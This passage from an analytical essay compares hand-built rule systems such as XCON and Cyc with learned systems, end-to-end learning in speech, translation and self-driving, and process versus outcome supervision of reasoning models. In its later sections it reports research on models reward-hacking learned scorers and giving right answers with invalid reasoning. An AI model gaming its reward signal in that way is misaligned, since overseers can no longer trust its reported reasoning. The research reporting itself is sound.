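Digital responded with a new rule language called RIME ("R1's Implicit Made Explicit"). Its designers wanted programmers to state the purpose and order of the steps explicitly, instead of relying on how the interpreter chose between rules. Wright and colleagues add that XCON's product knowledge had become too much for one person to maintain, and that Digital divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise. Yen and colleagues proposed a similar separation, in which a rule specifies only which operation to perform, such as showing a car's status, and separate methods define how to do it in each situation. The programmer must also specify how the system should choose if several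 methods apply. Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential to make XCON easier to maintain while Digital was still writing the new version, so their paper can't show how much the rewrite eventually saved.

These problems also apply to process-based AI, because a supervisor who approves each step separately has not checked how the steps work together, and more goes unchecked as steps are added. A commenter on *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* suspected that a large hand-written program is harder to predict than a trained model. The commenter also argued that both can fail badly on inputs chosen by an adversary, but that engineers can probably generate such inputs automatically for a trained model and guard against them. If so, people should spend their limited time specifying the outcome they want rather than improving a complicated set of steps.

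XCON lends this some support. Digital had experts inspect finished layouts to find out whether the program was good enough, as it would have done with a trained model. But when the experts found a mistake, McDermott could easily fix it by finding the faulty rule and editing it. A trained model has no such rule to edit. More training may remove the mistake, but it may also change answers that were correct. So as rules multiply, they lose much of their advantage over trained models in predictability, but less of their advantage in ease of repair.

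### Cheaper ways to maintain rules

Some of XCON's difficulties came from the way Digital wrote the rules. AT&T's PROSE, built by Wright and colleagues, configured telephone switching equipment. For certain products, its knowledge changed by 40 to 50% a year, almost as fast as XCON's. But PROSE was declarative. Its engineers described what a valid product looks like, and the language, C-Classic, derived the consequences.

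For example, one type of shelf has seven slots that two kinds of circuit pack share. The engineers stated that the number of packs of one kind can't exceed seven minus the number of the other. That statement is true whatever the program is doing, so nobody has to think about when it fires. C-Classic also checked for contradictions and often flagged them before the program ran. Product experts could follow the statements with a little help, and they sat in on code reviews, so reviewers could check both the programming and the facts in a single meeting. The same knowledge base could produce a configuration from a few requirements or check one that a customer had drawn up by hand.

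Before PROSE, AT&T generally needed seven to fourteen days to get a manually prepared specification for one of these products to the factory. PROSE could send a valid order at the push of a button. The tradeoff was a more limited language, which could not express "not" or a true "or", although the engineers found that they could usually do without them. Wright and colleagues were describing their own product, so their view that maintenance had become clean and straightforward calls for some caution. Still, their team kept up with roughly the same rate of change that XCON faced.

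However, a declarative language can't make the knowledge complete. In *Knowledge maintenance*, a review of the field, Menzies (1999) warns against assuming that flaws become obvious once people express knowledge at a high enough level. Menzies also cites the experience of Paul Compton, an Australian researcher whose expert system always seemed to need one more important change, even though its subject was stable. XCON's rules went out of date because of new products. Compton's experience suggests that a rule base would need continual additions even if its subject didn't change, since specialists remember many exceptions only when they see a case the system gets wrong.

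Compton and colleagues designed ripple-down rules around that observation. When the system gives a wrong answer, the expert supplies the right one and picks out a feature that distinguishes this case from the one that prompted the original rule. The system then attaches the new rule to the old one as an exception. The new rule can fire only where the old rule would have given its answer, so it can't change the answer in any other case. The expert can do all this without looking at the rest of the rules or needing a knowledge engineer.

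This makes each change very quick. Compton, Peters and colleagues reported in *Experience with ripple-down rules* (2006) that staff at one pathology laboratory added more than 16,000 rules in 29 months, while the system interpreted about six million cases. Each rule took a minute or two. At two minutes each, XCON's 3,100 yearly changes would take just over 100 hours, compared with 12,400 in the earlier estimate.

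XCON could not have saved that much. Commenting on a blood test means choosing the right remarks for one case, whereas a configurator goes through a thousand dependent steps, and correcting one can affect all the later ones. The minutes also exclude the time specialists spend reading reports and noticing errors, which the laboratory's staff already did as part of their jobs. Exceptions to exceptions are also hard to read as a whole, and the method reduces maintenance work partly because its users accept that nobody will review the entire rule base.

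Another way to keep maintenance costs down is to keep the rule set small. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of how well language models recommend repairs, draws on hand-written rules that have been used for years to detect faults in building equipment from sensor readings. The collection grew over seven years from 18 rules for three types of equipment to 118 rules for 16 types, with 11 major updates and contributions from ten specialists. Those 118 rules form fewer than 7,000 possible pairs, compared with XCON's 19 million. The rule writers also had published engineering guidelines to start from, just as the banks and agencies had existing manuals to turn into business rules. *DiagnosticIQ* leaves fault detection to these rules and uses language models only to recommend what to do about the faults.

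### Cyc and the value of one more rule

Doug Lenat, who had advised the expert systems vendor Inference, began the Cyc project in 1984 to write down the common sense that specialist programs lack, such as that people stay dead once they die or that a glass has to be upright to hold water. Lenat thought that expert systems were brittle because they contained no knowledge outside their narrow subjects. Once Cyc had enough general knowledge, it was supposed to start learning by reading, which would reduce the need for hand-written entries.

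In the mid-1980s, Lenat estimated that Cyc would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years to build. By his death in 2023, it had taken around 2,000 person-years and held some 30 million statements. Cyc had paying customers, including government agencies and a hospital, but it never became able to learn most of its knowledge automatically. Language models trained on ordinary text acquired a good deal of everyday knowledge without anyone writing it as rules.

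At 1,800 hours to the person-year, Cyc's statements took an average of about seven minutes each, ranging from single facts that staff could import in bulk to principles that took days of argument. Cyc needed an enormous number of statements, and most of them were worth very little on their own. That seems to have held the project back, rather than the labour each statement took.

XCON was in a much better position than Cyc. Digital knew which components it was about to sell, so each new rule let XCON configure a specific set of orders correctly. A rule could therefore be worth hours or even days of work, while Cyc struggled even when a rule took minutes. Expert labour limits a hand-built system once the next rule brings in less than it costs to write, which happens sooner in a broad, open-ended subject than in a narrow one with known and expensive errors. The second premise is therefore much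 stronger against a hand-written general assistant than against a configurator.

### Learned systems need upkeep too

Trained models also need maintenance. In the classic paper on the subject, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described how such systems become expensive to run. The model is usually a small part of the software, surrounded by code that collects data, checks it and delivers the results. They suggested that as little as 5% of the code in a mature system might do any machine learning.

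Their main warning closely resembles XCON's problem with interacting rules. Training sets a model's weights using all its inputs together, so changing one input may change the importance of every other. They called this "changing anything changes everything". Other teams may also start using a model's output without telling its owners, who then break those teams' products by improving the model. XCON's maintainers could at least divide their rules into modules and give each to a specialist, which nobody can do with the weights of a jointly trained network.

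Models also go out of date. Vela and colleagues tested this in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), using four common types of model on 32 datasets from fields such as healthcare, transport and finance. They trained each model on data from one period and tested it on data from later ones, and its quality fell in 91% of cases. Some models declined gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed suddenly. A company has to watch for both and decide when to retrain.

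None of this work gives a cost per change to compare with the estimate for XCON, so it can't show that learned systems are cheaper to maintain overall. Retraining needs recent data, computing power, engineers and often people to label examples, but unlike maintaining hand-written rules, it doesn't need a specialist to work out and write down each new regularity. If customers' use of a product supplies the data, the company gets much of its training material as a by-product of doing business. One round of retraining can correct thousands of errors that nobody has individually identified, whereas XCON's maintainers had to understand each error before they could fix it.

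## How end-to-end learning replaced hand-built stages

The second premise also includes the claim that learned systems beat hand-built ones because they improve with more data and computing power. Speech recognition and machine translation are the clearest completed cases. In each, developers first replaced hand-written knowledge with stages trained separately on data, and years later replaced those stages with a single network. The second change is the closer precedent for Ought's process-based systems, because they already use trained models inside each step.

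### The bitter lesson

The usual statement of this claim is Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning (training a program through rewards), argued from the falling price of computing. If a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years, it buys 32 times as much after ten. Researchers tend to plan as though the amount were fixed, so adding their own knowledge of the subject looks like the best way to improve a program. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, partly because the added knowledge complicates the program and makes extra computing power harder to use. The breakthrough eventually comes from search and learning, the two general methods that Sutton thinks keep improving however much computing power is added.

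Sutton gave four examples. In 1997, a chess computer that relied on deep search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed about twenty years later, when a program combined search with learning from games against itself. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, trained networks replaced hand-designed methods of finding edges and shapes.

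These examples aren't equally good. Deep Blue, the 1997 chess machine, scored positions using about 8,000 features that its designers had chosen, so it combined brute force with a lot of hand-built knowledge. Sutton admits that learning played little part in it. In all four tasks, a computer can easily score the results once people have supplied the rules or the right answers. And Sutton picked the tasks to illustrate the pattern, so they can't show how often it fails.

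A week later the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that learned systems shift human work to designing the network, choosing how to train it, and collecting and labelling the examples. The convolutional networks behind many successes in image recognition are designed on the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. Learning that from examples would take many times more computation. The networks lacked other useful knowledge, such as how to judge an object's true colour in changing light, and Brooks blamed this when one mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. He wanted people to compare the total cost of each solution, including the labels, the engineers and the electricity.

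Later evidence supports parts of both arguments. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., Google, 2020) tested image networks without convolution. They did slightly worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on about 1.3 million images, but better when trained on 300 million. The assumption built into convolution therefore helped until there was enough data to learn without it. Brooks also thought that slower progress in chips would make Sutton's approach impractical, but companies have since trained far larger models by buying more chips.

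A commenter on Brooks's post suggested that designers build in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones, but admitted that this is hard. A fixed series of readable steps can fail to do this in three ways.

### What separate stages lose

The first is that errors compound. Suppose a job goes through five stages, each right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the result is right 0.95⁵ of the time, or 77%. For the result to be right 95% of the time, each stage would have to be right about 99% of the time.

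That calculation assumes nobody notices a mistake. If a check after each stage catches and fixes half of them, the result is right 88% of the time, and a check that catches nine in ten raises this to 97.5%. People can add such checks when the steps are readable, though the checks cost money. Compounding is therefore a weaker argument against process-based AI than against a pipeline that nobody inspects. In joint training, the later parts instead learn to allow for the mistakes the earlier ones tend to make.

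Stages also lose information when they pass on their results. A speech recogniser might give "wreck a nice beach" a probability of 0.55 and "recognise speech" 0.45. If the speaker is giving a talk about software, that context might favour the second phrase by 0.9 to 0.1. Multiplying these numbers gives 0.055 for "wreck a nice beach" and 0.405 for "recognise speech", so the second phrase has about an 88% chance of being right. But if the recogniser passes on only its top guess, the next stage never receives the right answer.

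This problem can also be fixed without joint training. The recogniser could pass on both phrases with their probabilities, and a person could still read them. This gets harder when the useful information, such as all the signs that a pedestrian is about to cross the road, doesn't fit into a short list.

Tuning a part to its own goal can also make the whole system worse. Suppose a team is choosing between two object detectors for a car. In a test with 1,000 objects, only ten affect what the car should do next. One detector misses ten objects, including five of those that matter. The other misses 30, all of them cars parked on side streets that don't matter. The first scores 99% and the second 97%, so if the team looks only at detection scores, it will choose the more dangerous detector.

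Wang, Acero and Chelba found in *Is Word Error Rate a Good Indicator for Spoken Language Understanding Accuracy* (2003) that a system can understand spoken requests better while transcribing them less accurately. They replaced the part that predicts likely word sequences with one designed for understanding requests. Word errors rose by 46%, but mistakes about what the speaker wanted fell by up to 17%. A process-based supervisor that judged only the transcript would have rejected the better design.

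### Speech recognition

Sutton's speech example is a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Statistical methods won less completely than his essay suggests. Harpy, the Carnegie Mellon program that met DARPA's targets in 1976, still depended on hand-written grammar and pronunciations for about 1,000 words. Its builders combined this knowledge into one large network of possible sentences, which the computer searched for the best match to the recording.

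By the 1990s, a typical recogniser had five parts. The first cut the recording into about 100 slices a second and measured the sound in each. An acoustic model scored how well the slices matched each phoneme, the basic unit of sound in a language. A dictionary, usually written by linguists, gave the phonemes in each word. A language model scored how likely a sequence of words was, and a decoder looked for the sentence with the best combined score. The acoustic and language models learned from data, but separately. Because the decoder combined their scores, these systems had already largely dealt with the "nice beach" problem.

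The first big gain from deep learning left this structure in place. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (2011), Seide, Li and Yu put a neural network inside the acoustic model and kept the other stages. The word error rate on recorded telephone conversations fell from 27.4% to 18.5% with the same 309 hours of training speech. A 2012 review by Hinton, Deng and colleagues reported that the older kind of model needed about 2,000 hours to do as well.

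Developers then began removing the stages. Deep Speech, which Hannun and colleagues built at the Chinese company Baidu in 2014, had no phoneme dictionary. In *State-of-the-Art Speech Recognition With Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2017), Chiu and colleagues at Google trained one network to do the work of the acoustic model, the dictionary and the language model. The network got 5.6% of words wrong on voice searches, compared with 6.7% for Google's best conventional system. It also took up 0.4 gigabytes instead of 7.2, making it much easier to fit on a phone.

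Replacing one stage with a better learned model cut errors by about a third, and people could still read what passed between the stages. Merging the stages cut errors by about a sixth. These figures come from different tests and can't be compared exactly, but they suggest that much of the improvement credited to end-to-end learning came from the learning itself rather than from merging the stages. A company that kept the stages and used good models inside them would have been behind, but not hopelessly, and would have had to maintain several components while its rival maintained one.

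The savings in labour were smaller than the second premise implies, at least for English. Carnegie Mellon's free pronouncing dictionary has about 134,000 entries. Writing them at a minute each would take around 2,200 hours, a little over one person-year. Baidu's Deep Speech 2 learned English from about 12,000 hours of transcribed speech. If typing out an hour of speech takes five hours, transcribing all of it would take 60,000 hours, or 33 person-years.

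The older systems needed transcripts too, and Baidu didn't have to produce all of its own, so the difference in cost is less than these totals. But Brooks was right that the human work had moved. The people doing it no longer had to be linguists, and the company could hire as many of them as it needed. Baidu also used nearly the same design for Mandarin, without anyone having to write out how Mandarin words sound. A firm with hand-built stages would have found this reuse harder to match than any saving on a single language.

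### Machine translation

Early commercial translation programs, such as SYSTRAN, used rules for each stage. They looked up the words, worked out the sentence's grammar, applied rules to convert its structure to the other language, and put the new words in the right form. The conversion rules are specific to a pair of languages and usually to one direction. Translating among n languages involves n(n − 1) directions, or 90 for ten languages and 9,900 for a hundred.

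In the late 1980s, IBM researchers began building programs that learned to translate from the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. Later systems split a sentence into short phrases, looked each one up in a table learned from translated documents, rearranged the results and used a language model to choose the most fluent version. Google switched to its own phrase-based system in 2007. An engineer could open the phrase table, see which translations the program had learned for "bank", and delete a wrong one.

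In 2016, Google replaced its phrase-based system with a neural network trained to produce the whole translated sentence. Wu, Schuster and colleagues, in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, reported that the network reduced translation errors by an average of 60%, meaning that it closed that share of the gap between the old system and human translators. People rated the translations from 0 to 6. For English to Spanish, the old system scored 4.89, the new one 5.43 and human translators 5.50, which closed 87% of the gap. For Chinese to English, the scores were 3.69, 4.26 and 4.64, which closed 60%. The test sentences were short and isolated, which made them easier to translate than a real document.

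Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said that about 500 lines of code had replaced 500,000. The 500 lines exclude TensorFlow, the software library that does the underlying mathematics, and the code Google still needed to collect and clean the training data. But Google could use TensorFlow for hundreds of other products, whereas phrase tables are useful only for translation. A single network could also learn several languages at once, so Google no longer had to work on every language pair separately.

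Machine translation was a much clearer win for joint training than speech recognition, because the older phrase-based system had also learned from data. The two systems differed mainly in how they were built and trained. Google gave up the ability to correct individual phrases, but users judged the finished translation and had never seen the phrase table.

### Driving

Self-driving systems once had four main stages. Perception found the objects around the car, prediction estimated where they would go, planning chose a path, and control turned that path into steering and braking. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, published in late 2025, compares how three leading companies have moved away from this design.

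End-to-end learning replaced hand-built stages mainly because information was lost between the stages. In older self-driving systems, a programmer decided what to record about each vehicle, perhaps its type, its speed and whether a turn signal was on. Dmitri Dolgov, co-head of the robotaxi company Waymo, said that nobody can list all the variables needed to drive well. Waymo now appears to describe each object with a long list of numbers whose meaning the network learns during training. For a pedestrian, these might capture the position of the head and arms.

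Tesla scrapped its modular code for a similar reason. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the modular version had been much easier to debug, but turning human values into code was really difficult. Tesla now trains a network to turn camera images into driving commands. Wayve, a British company founded in 2017, has promoted a single network from the start, although its diagrams also include a "safety expert" subsystem that it has not explained in detail.

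Waymo also trains its system end to end. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov said, "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end." The company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three large components. The first combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) and reacts quickly. The second, a slower model trained using Google's Gemini, helps with unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. The third, a decoder, uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and propose a path for the car. During training, error signals from the decoder adjust the other two components.

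Waymo kept a set of outputs that people can read. Alongside the learned numbers, the system produces explicit objects and road features, so engineers can check whether it detected every pedestrian in a test scene. A separate program on the car then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block it. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) quotes Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai saying that "pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar" at Waymo's scale.

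This doesn't make Waymo's cars transparent in the sense that safety researchers want. The decoder also receives the learned numbers, so the readable list of objects may leave out whatever caused the car to brake. The separate program checks the proposed path but doesn't show how the system arrived at it. Waymo has kept enough structure to test the system's parts and veto their output, but joint training determines most of what passes between them.

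Waymo has also been moving toward its rivals' approach. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that the industry's many specialised modules, such as those for pedestrians and traffic lights, became "unmaintainable at scale". Waymo merged its own into fewer, larger models. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 presentation on Waymo's research, Vanhoucke reported that performance improves with larger models, more data and more computing power while the model runs. This fits Sutton's account. Waymo disagrees with Tesla and Wayve mainly about whether the last few divisions between stages are worth keeping.

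| | Waymo | Tesla | Wayve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main design | Two networks that interpret the scene and a decoder that plans | One network from cameras to driving commands | One network, plus a "safety expert" subsystem |
| Trained end to end | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Driving with nobody at the wheel | 271.3 million miles by June 2026 | Nearly 2 million miles by September 2026 | None in its London service, which uses safety drivers |

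Waymo has by far the best safety record. In its own data to June 2026, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million driverless miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The human figure is adjusted for unreported crashes, and the adjustment may not be accurate for every city. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by IIHS, which American insurers fund, found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police were 68% less common overall, but only 35% less common in San Francisco.

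Tesla's record is harder to judge. Its robotaxis had 14 crashes in their first eight months in Austin, Texas, when human monitors were still in the cars. Fortune (2026) put this at one crash every 57,000 miles, eight times the rate for American drivers. That comparison is probably too harsh, because robotaxi companies have to report many small bumps that ordinary drivers don't. IIHS judged that only 22% of the automated crashes it reviewed would normally have been reported to the police. If the same share applied to Tesla's 14 crashes, its rate would be about twice the human one. Tesla's share could be higher, since in 2025 regulators stopped requiring reports of some minor incidents.

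Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counted 24 driverless crashes in federal filings up to September, over nearly two million miles. Motorhead criticizes Tesla, but the filings are public. Two million miles is too little driving to rank the two designs, because at Waymo's injury rate in Austin it would produce about one injury crash, and one or two more would double or triple Tesla's rate. In five of Tesla's 43 robotaxi crashes since July 2025, a remote operator was driving, usually because the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company.

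The Cybercab, a Tesla model built for this service, started carrying passengers in September 2026. It had eight crashes in two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four of them happened during driverless service, at about 8 km/h or less, and that the two with reported injuries happened in tests with a driver aboard.

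Waymo leads in driverless rides. By February 2026, it was providing more than 400,000 a week in six American metropolitan areas, according to another Fortune article (2026). Wayve (2026) announced its London service with Uber in September. The service had permission for 15 supervised cars at launch, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Uber, Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service*.

But Tesla has found many more buyers for a product that still needs an attentive human. 苏 (2026) reports 1.74 million active subscriptions to Tesla's supervised driving software, 67% more than a year earlier, in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, an article on the company's third-quarter results. Customers will evidently pay for an end-to-end system that lacks a long driverless record when a driver can take over. Waymo's extra checks may be worth their cost when there is no driver, and approval rules for driverless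 cars also affect which companies can sell which products.

Waymo's record shows that a company can keep readable intermediate outputs and an independent check while leading a market in which everyone trains end to end. It doesn't prove that this structure is better. Waymo started in 2009, uses lidar and detailed maps that Tesla does without, and has driven over a hundred times as many driverless miles, and any of these could explain its lead. Waymo also gains if regulators and the public come to expect the safeguards it already has.

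### Where more data doesn't help

Joint training loses its advantage when examples of good final results are scarce. Koehn and Knowles measured this for English-to-Spanish translation in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017). They trained a neural network and a phrase-based system on increasing amounts of translated text and scored both with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. With about 400,000 words, the network scored 1.6 and the phrase-based system 16.4. The network overtook the phrase-based system at around 24 million words. A firm selling translation for a language with few translated documents would therefore have been right to keep a phrase-based system in 2017.

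Stages can also learn from data that an end-to-end system can't easily use. To translate speech directly, a network needs recordings paired with translations, which are scarce. A two-stage system can learn recognition from plentiful ordinary transcripts and translation from plentiful ordinary documents. Bentivogli and colleagues compared the two designs in *Cascade versus Direct Speech Translation* (2021) and found that the direct systems had only just caught up. The direct design had an advantage in principle because it avoids the compounding errors and lost information of separate stages, but for years the shortage of paired data offset that advantage.

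Slow results cause a similar problem, and Ought saw them as an opening for process-based systems. Suppose a company makes 20 major investments a year and learns after five years whether each one worked. It would need about 780 results, or 39 years of investments, to tell whether a method succeeds 55% of the time or only 50%. Training a model on those results would take longer still. A supervisor who can recognise good reasoning could judge each proposal the day it was made.

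Developers can sometimes make up for scarce results. Waymo creates rare traffic situations in simulation, and its Gemini-trained component adds knowledge from outside driving. Simulation works for cars because engineers understand how cars move and can compare simulated traffic with millions of miles of real driving. No one has a comparably reliable simulator for a merger or a change in pension policy. Large models may still give useful advice on these decisions, using what they learned from text.

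Written rules are a different kind of exception, because the rule defines the right answer. If a contract pays $20 an hour and time and a half after 40 hours, someone who works 45 hours is owed $950. A payroll program with the correct rule gets this right every time. A trained model that was right on 99.9% of payslips would still pay ten people the wrong amount each month at a company with 10,000 employees. Learned models are useful for related tasks, such as reading receipts or sorting expenses, but training on more payslips can't make a model more accurate than the rule. If the overtime rate changes, somebody edits one number in the program, but a model trained on earlier payslips has learned the old rate.

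## Training on steps compared with training on results

The third premise of the argument from history is that process-supervised AI has the same cost structure as hand-built systems, so each improvement needs more expert labour. A process-supervised model gets most of its knowledge from ordinary training, but a person or a program still has to judge its steps. Since 2022, researchers have compared judging steps with judging only results, mostly in mathematics. Mathematics is a hard test for step labels because a computer can mark final answers for almost nothing.

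### How a process reward model works

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built the best-known process reward model. A language model wrote solutions with one step per line. People read each solution from the top and marked each step positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. One problem concerned a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. Calling the numerator x and writing the denominator as 3x − 7 are both good steps. If the model then wrote 5x = 7x − 14, the reader would mark that step negative, because the right side should be 6x − 14.

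The researchers then trained another model to predict these labels. After each step, it estimates the probability that the step is correct, and the product of these probabilities is the score for the whole solution. Four steps at 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.95 give a score of 0.89. If the third falls to 0.10, the score falls to 0.09. An outcome reward model instead learns from solutions labelled only by whether the final answer is right, and gives each new solution a single score.

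Developers can use either kind of scorer in two ways. In reranking, the original model writes many solutions, say 100, and the scorer picks one. The original model doesn't change. In reinforcement learning, developers train the original model to write solutions that score higher.

### Similar answers, different reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of the two methods in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained a language model with 70 billion weights on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems with whole-number answers. The process-based version learned to imitate full solutions written by people. The outcome-based version was given five worked examples, wrote its own solutions to the training problems, and learned from those that ended in the right number.

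Each version then generated 96 solutions to every test problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected among them. People also checked for faulty steps in a sample of the solutions with correct answers.

| Training | How the answer was chosen | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating full solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
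| Imitating full solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating full solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training produced nearly the same share of wrong answers, although the outcome-based version needed people to supply only one to four tokens (short pieces of text) of answer per question, instead of hundreds. But the reasoning differed. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The outcome-trained model correctly answered that he uses 12 masks every two days, but it wrote in its reasoning that "there are 2 days in a day". The reasoning figures are noisy because the readers often disagreed. The 19.8% would fall to 7.9% if only faults that both readers saw were counted.

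The outcome reward model was trained on whether final answers were right, yet its step-by-step predictions matched human judgements of the steps more often (85% of the time) than they matched its training labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer internally. They warned that this might not hold outside mathematics, where bad steps can more often lead to good results.

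The process reward model needed 9,856 step labels, and it beat the outcome version by less than a percentage point on both measures. On this evidence, a customer who wanted only answers would have had little reason to pay for step labels.

### What 800,000 labels bought

Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, harder competition problems and about 80 times as many step labels. Their process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It beat both the outcome reward model and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a survey of such techniques, estimates the gain over outcome supervision at about 8%. On 234 questions from recent physics, chemistry, calculus and mathematics exams, the process reward model chose correctly 72.9% of the time,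 the outcome reward model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

The two scorers had learned from different solutions, so the comparison wasn't entirely fair. Lightman and colleagues then used their large process reward model, in place of human readers, to label identical sets of solutions for training smaller scorers. The scorers trained on steps still did better at every training set size. Training on a small number of step labels worked about as well as training on a large number of outcome labels, which may explain why Uesato's group had found so little difference.

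Lightman and colleagues called this a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performed better. However, they tested only reranking and did not train the model that wrote the solutions to score higher.

### What a step label costs

The OpenAI project collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions, and about 800,000 of the labels were usable. At 30 seconds per label, the full set would take roughly 9,000 hours, or five person-years. That is similar to the earlier estimate of 12,400 hours a year for XCON's rule changes.

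But step labels apply more widely than XCON's rules did. Each rule covered only the situation it described, and Digital had to replace it when the products changed. The labels trained a scorer that could judge steps nobody had labelled, including steps in chemistry and physics. They also stay valid longer, because algebra doesn't change as Digital's products did. Lightman and colleagues got more from each label by showing labellers wrong solutions that the current scorer rated highly. In a simulation with smaller models, this produced about 2.6 times as much improvement per label.

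Researchers soon found ways to label steps without human readers. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) belongs to a line of work in which a program stops a solution after a given step, has the model finish it several times, and counts how often it reaches the known answer. If six of eight attempts succeed, the step gets a score of 0.75. Labeling a ten-step solution with eight attempts per step takes 80 continuations, which require computing power but no specialist.

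These labels measure whether a step leads to success, not whether it is right. If a step contains an error that the model corrects in seven of eight attempts, the step is still labelled 0.875. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, give this as one reason to look for another method. Such a label is in effect an outcome label that a computer has assigned to a step, which weakens the safety case for process supervision.

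Formal tools can supply labels without that flaw. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) mentions step checkers trained on labels from formal verification software instead of human readers. Its own method replaces the learned scorer with programmed checks that each operation received and returned the right type of data. These checks are exact and take little compute, but they can only test properties that someone has been able to define.

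### Why DeepSeek set process reward models aside

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on results instead. On reasoning tasks, the training rewarded correct final answers and a required layout, without judging the reasoning itself. The first version, R1-Zero, learned without human examples of reasoning. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average human competitor. A majority vote over 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%.

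For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. Each answer's advantage was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 are right, each right one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every word in an answer gets the same advantage, so training reinforces the bad steps in a lucky solution along with the good ones. If all 16 are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem, so the method needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds.

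DeepSeek rejected learned scorers for these tasks, both process and outcome versions, because it found them prone to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them would take a lot of computing power and complicate the work. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) records two further reasons DeepSeek gave for dropping process reward models specifically: in general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct.

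DeepSeek did use learned scorers for general helpfulness, where no program can check the answer. But it used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. So it objected to training heavily against any learned scorer, including process reward models.

This largely explains why OpenAI and DeepSeek came to different conclusions. In reranking, a scorer's mistake matters only if the model happens to write a solution that triggers it. Reinforcement learning makes such solutions more common, because training strengthens whatever scores well. *VeriGate* (2026) likewise warns that a model can learn to exploit regular errors in a process reward model without reasoning any better.

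The amount of training matters too. Uesato and colleagues used reinforcement learning against a process reward model, and wrong answers fell from 14.1% to 12.9%. They trained for only five rounds on about 7,000 problems, while R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each. A reward model can be good enough for a short run like theirs and still fail in one as long as R1-Zero's.

DeepSeek's AIME scores depend only on the final number, so they don't measure how much of R1-Zero's reasoning was sound. People can read that reasoning, but the training never required it to be valid, and R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. DeepSeek showed that a company can get excellent answers to checkable questions without paying for step labels, but not that readers can rely on the reasoning that comes with those answers.

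### Proofs need a reader

A proof has no final number to compare with an answer key, so training on results alone doesn't work unless a program can check the proof. If the model writes in Lean, a computer checks every step automatically. For proofs in ordinary language, DeepSeek returned to judging the reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues describe training a verifier that reads a proof, lists its faults and grades it. Another check tests whether those faults are real, since the verifier could otherwise give the right grade while inventing faults. The team then trained a model to write proofs that the verifier grades more highly, and to find faults in its own proofs before the verifier grades them.

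The resulting system reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition. Specialists graded proofs for the verifier's initial training, but automatic labels replaced theirs entirely in the last two rounds. The verifier grades a whole proof, whereas the OpenAI design scores each step. Still, it shows that developers can train a model intensively against a verifier of its reasoning if they keep improving the verifier, and that this doesn't require a growing staff of experts.

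### Cheaper checkers and small models

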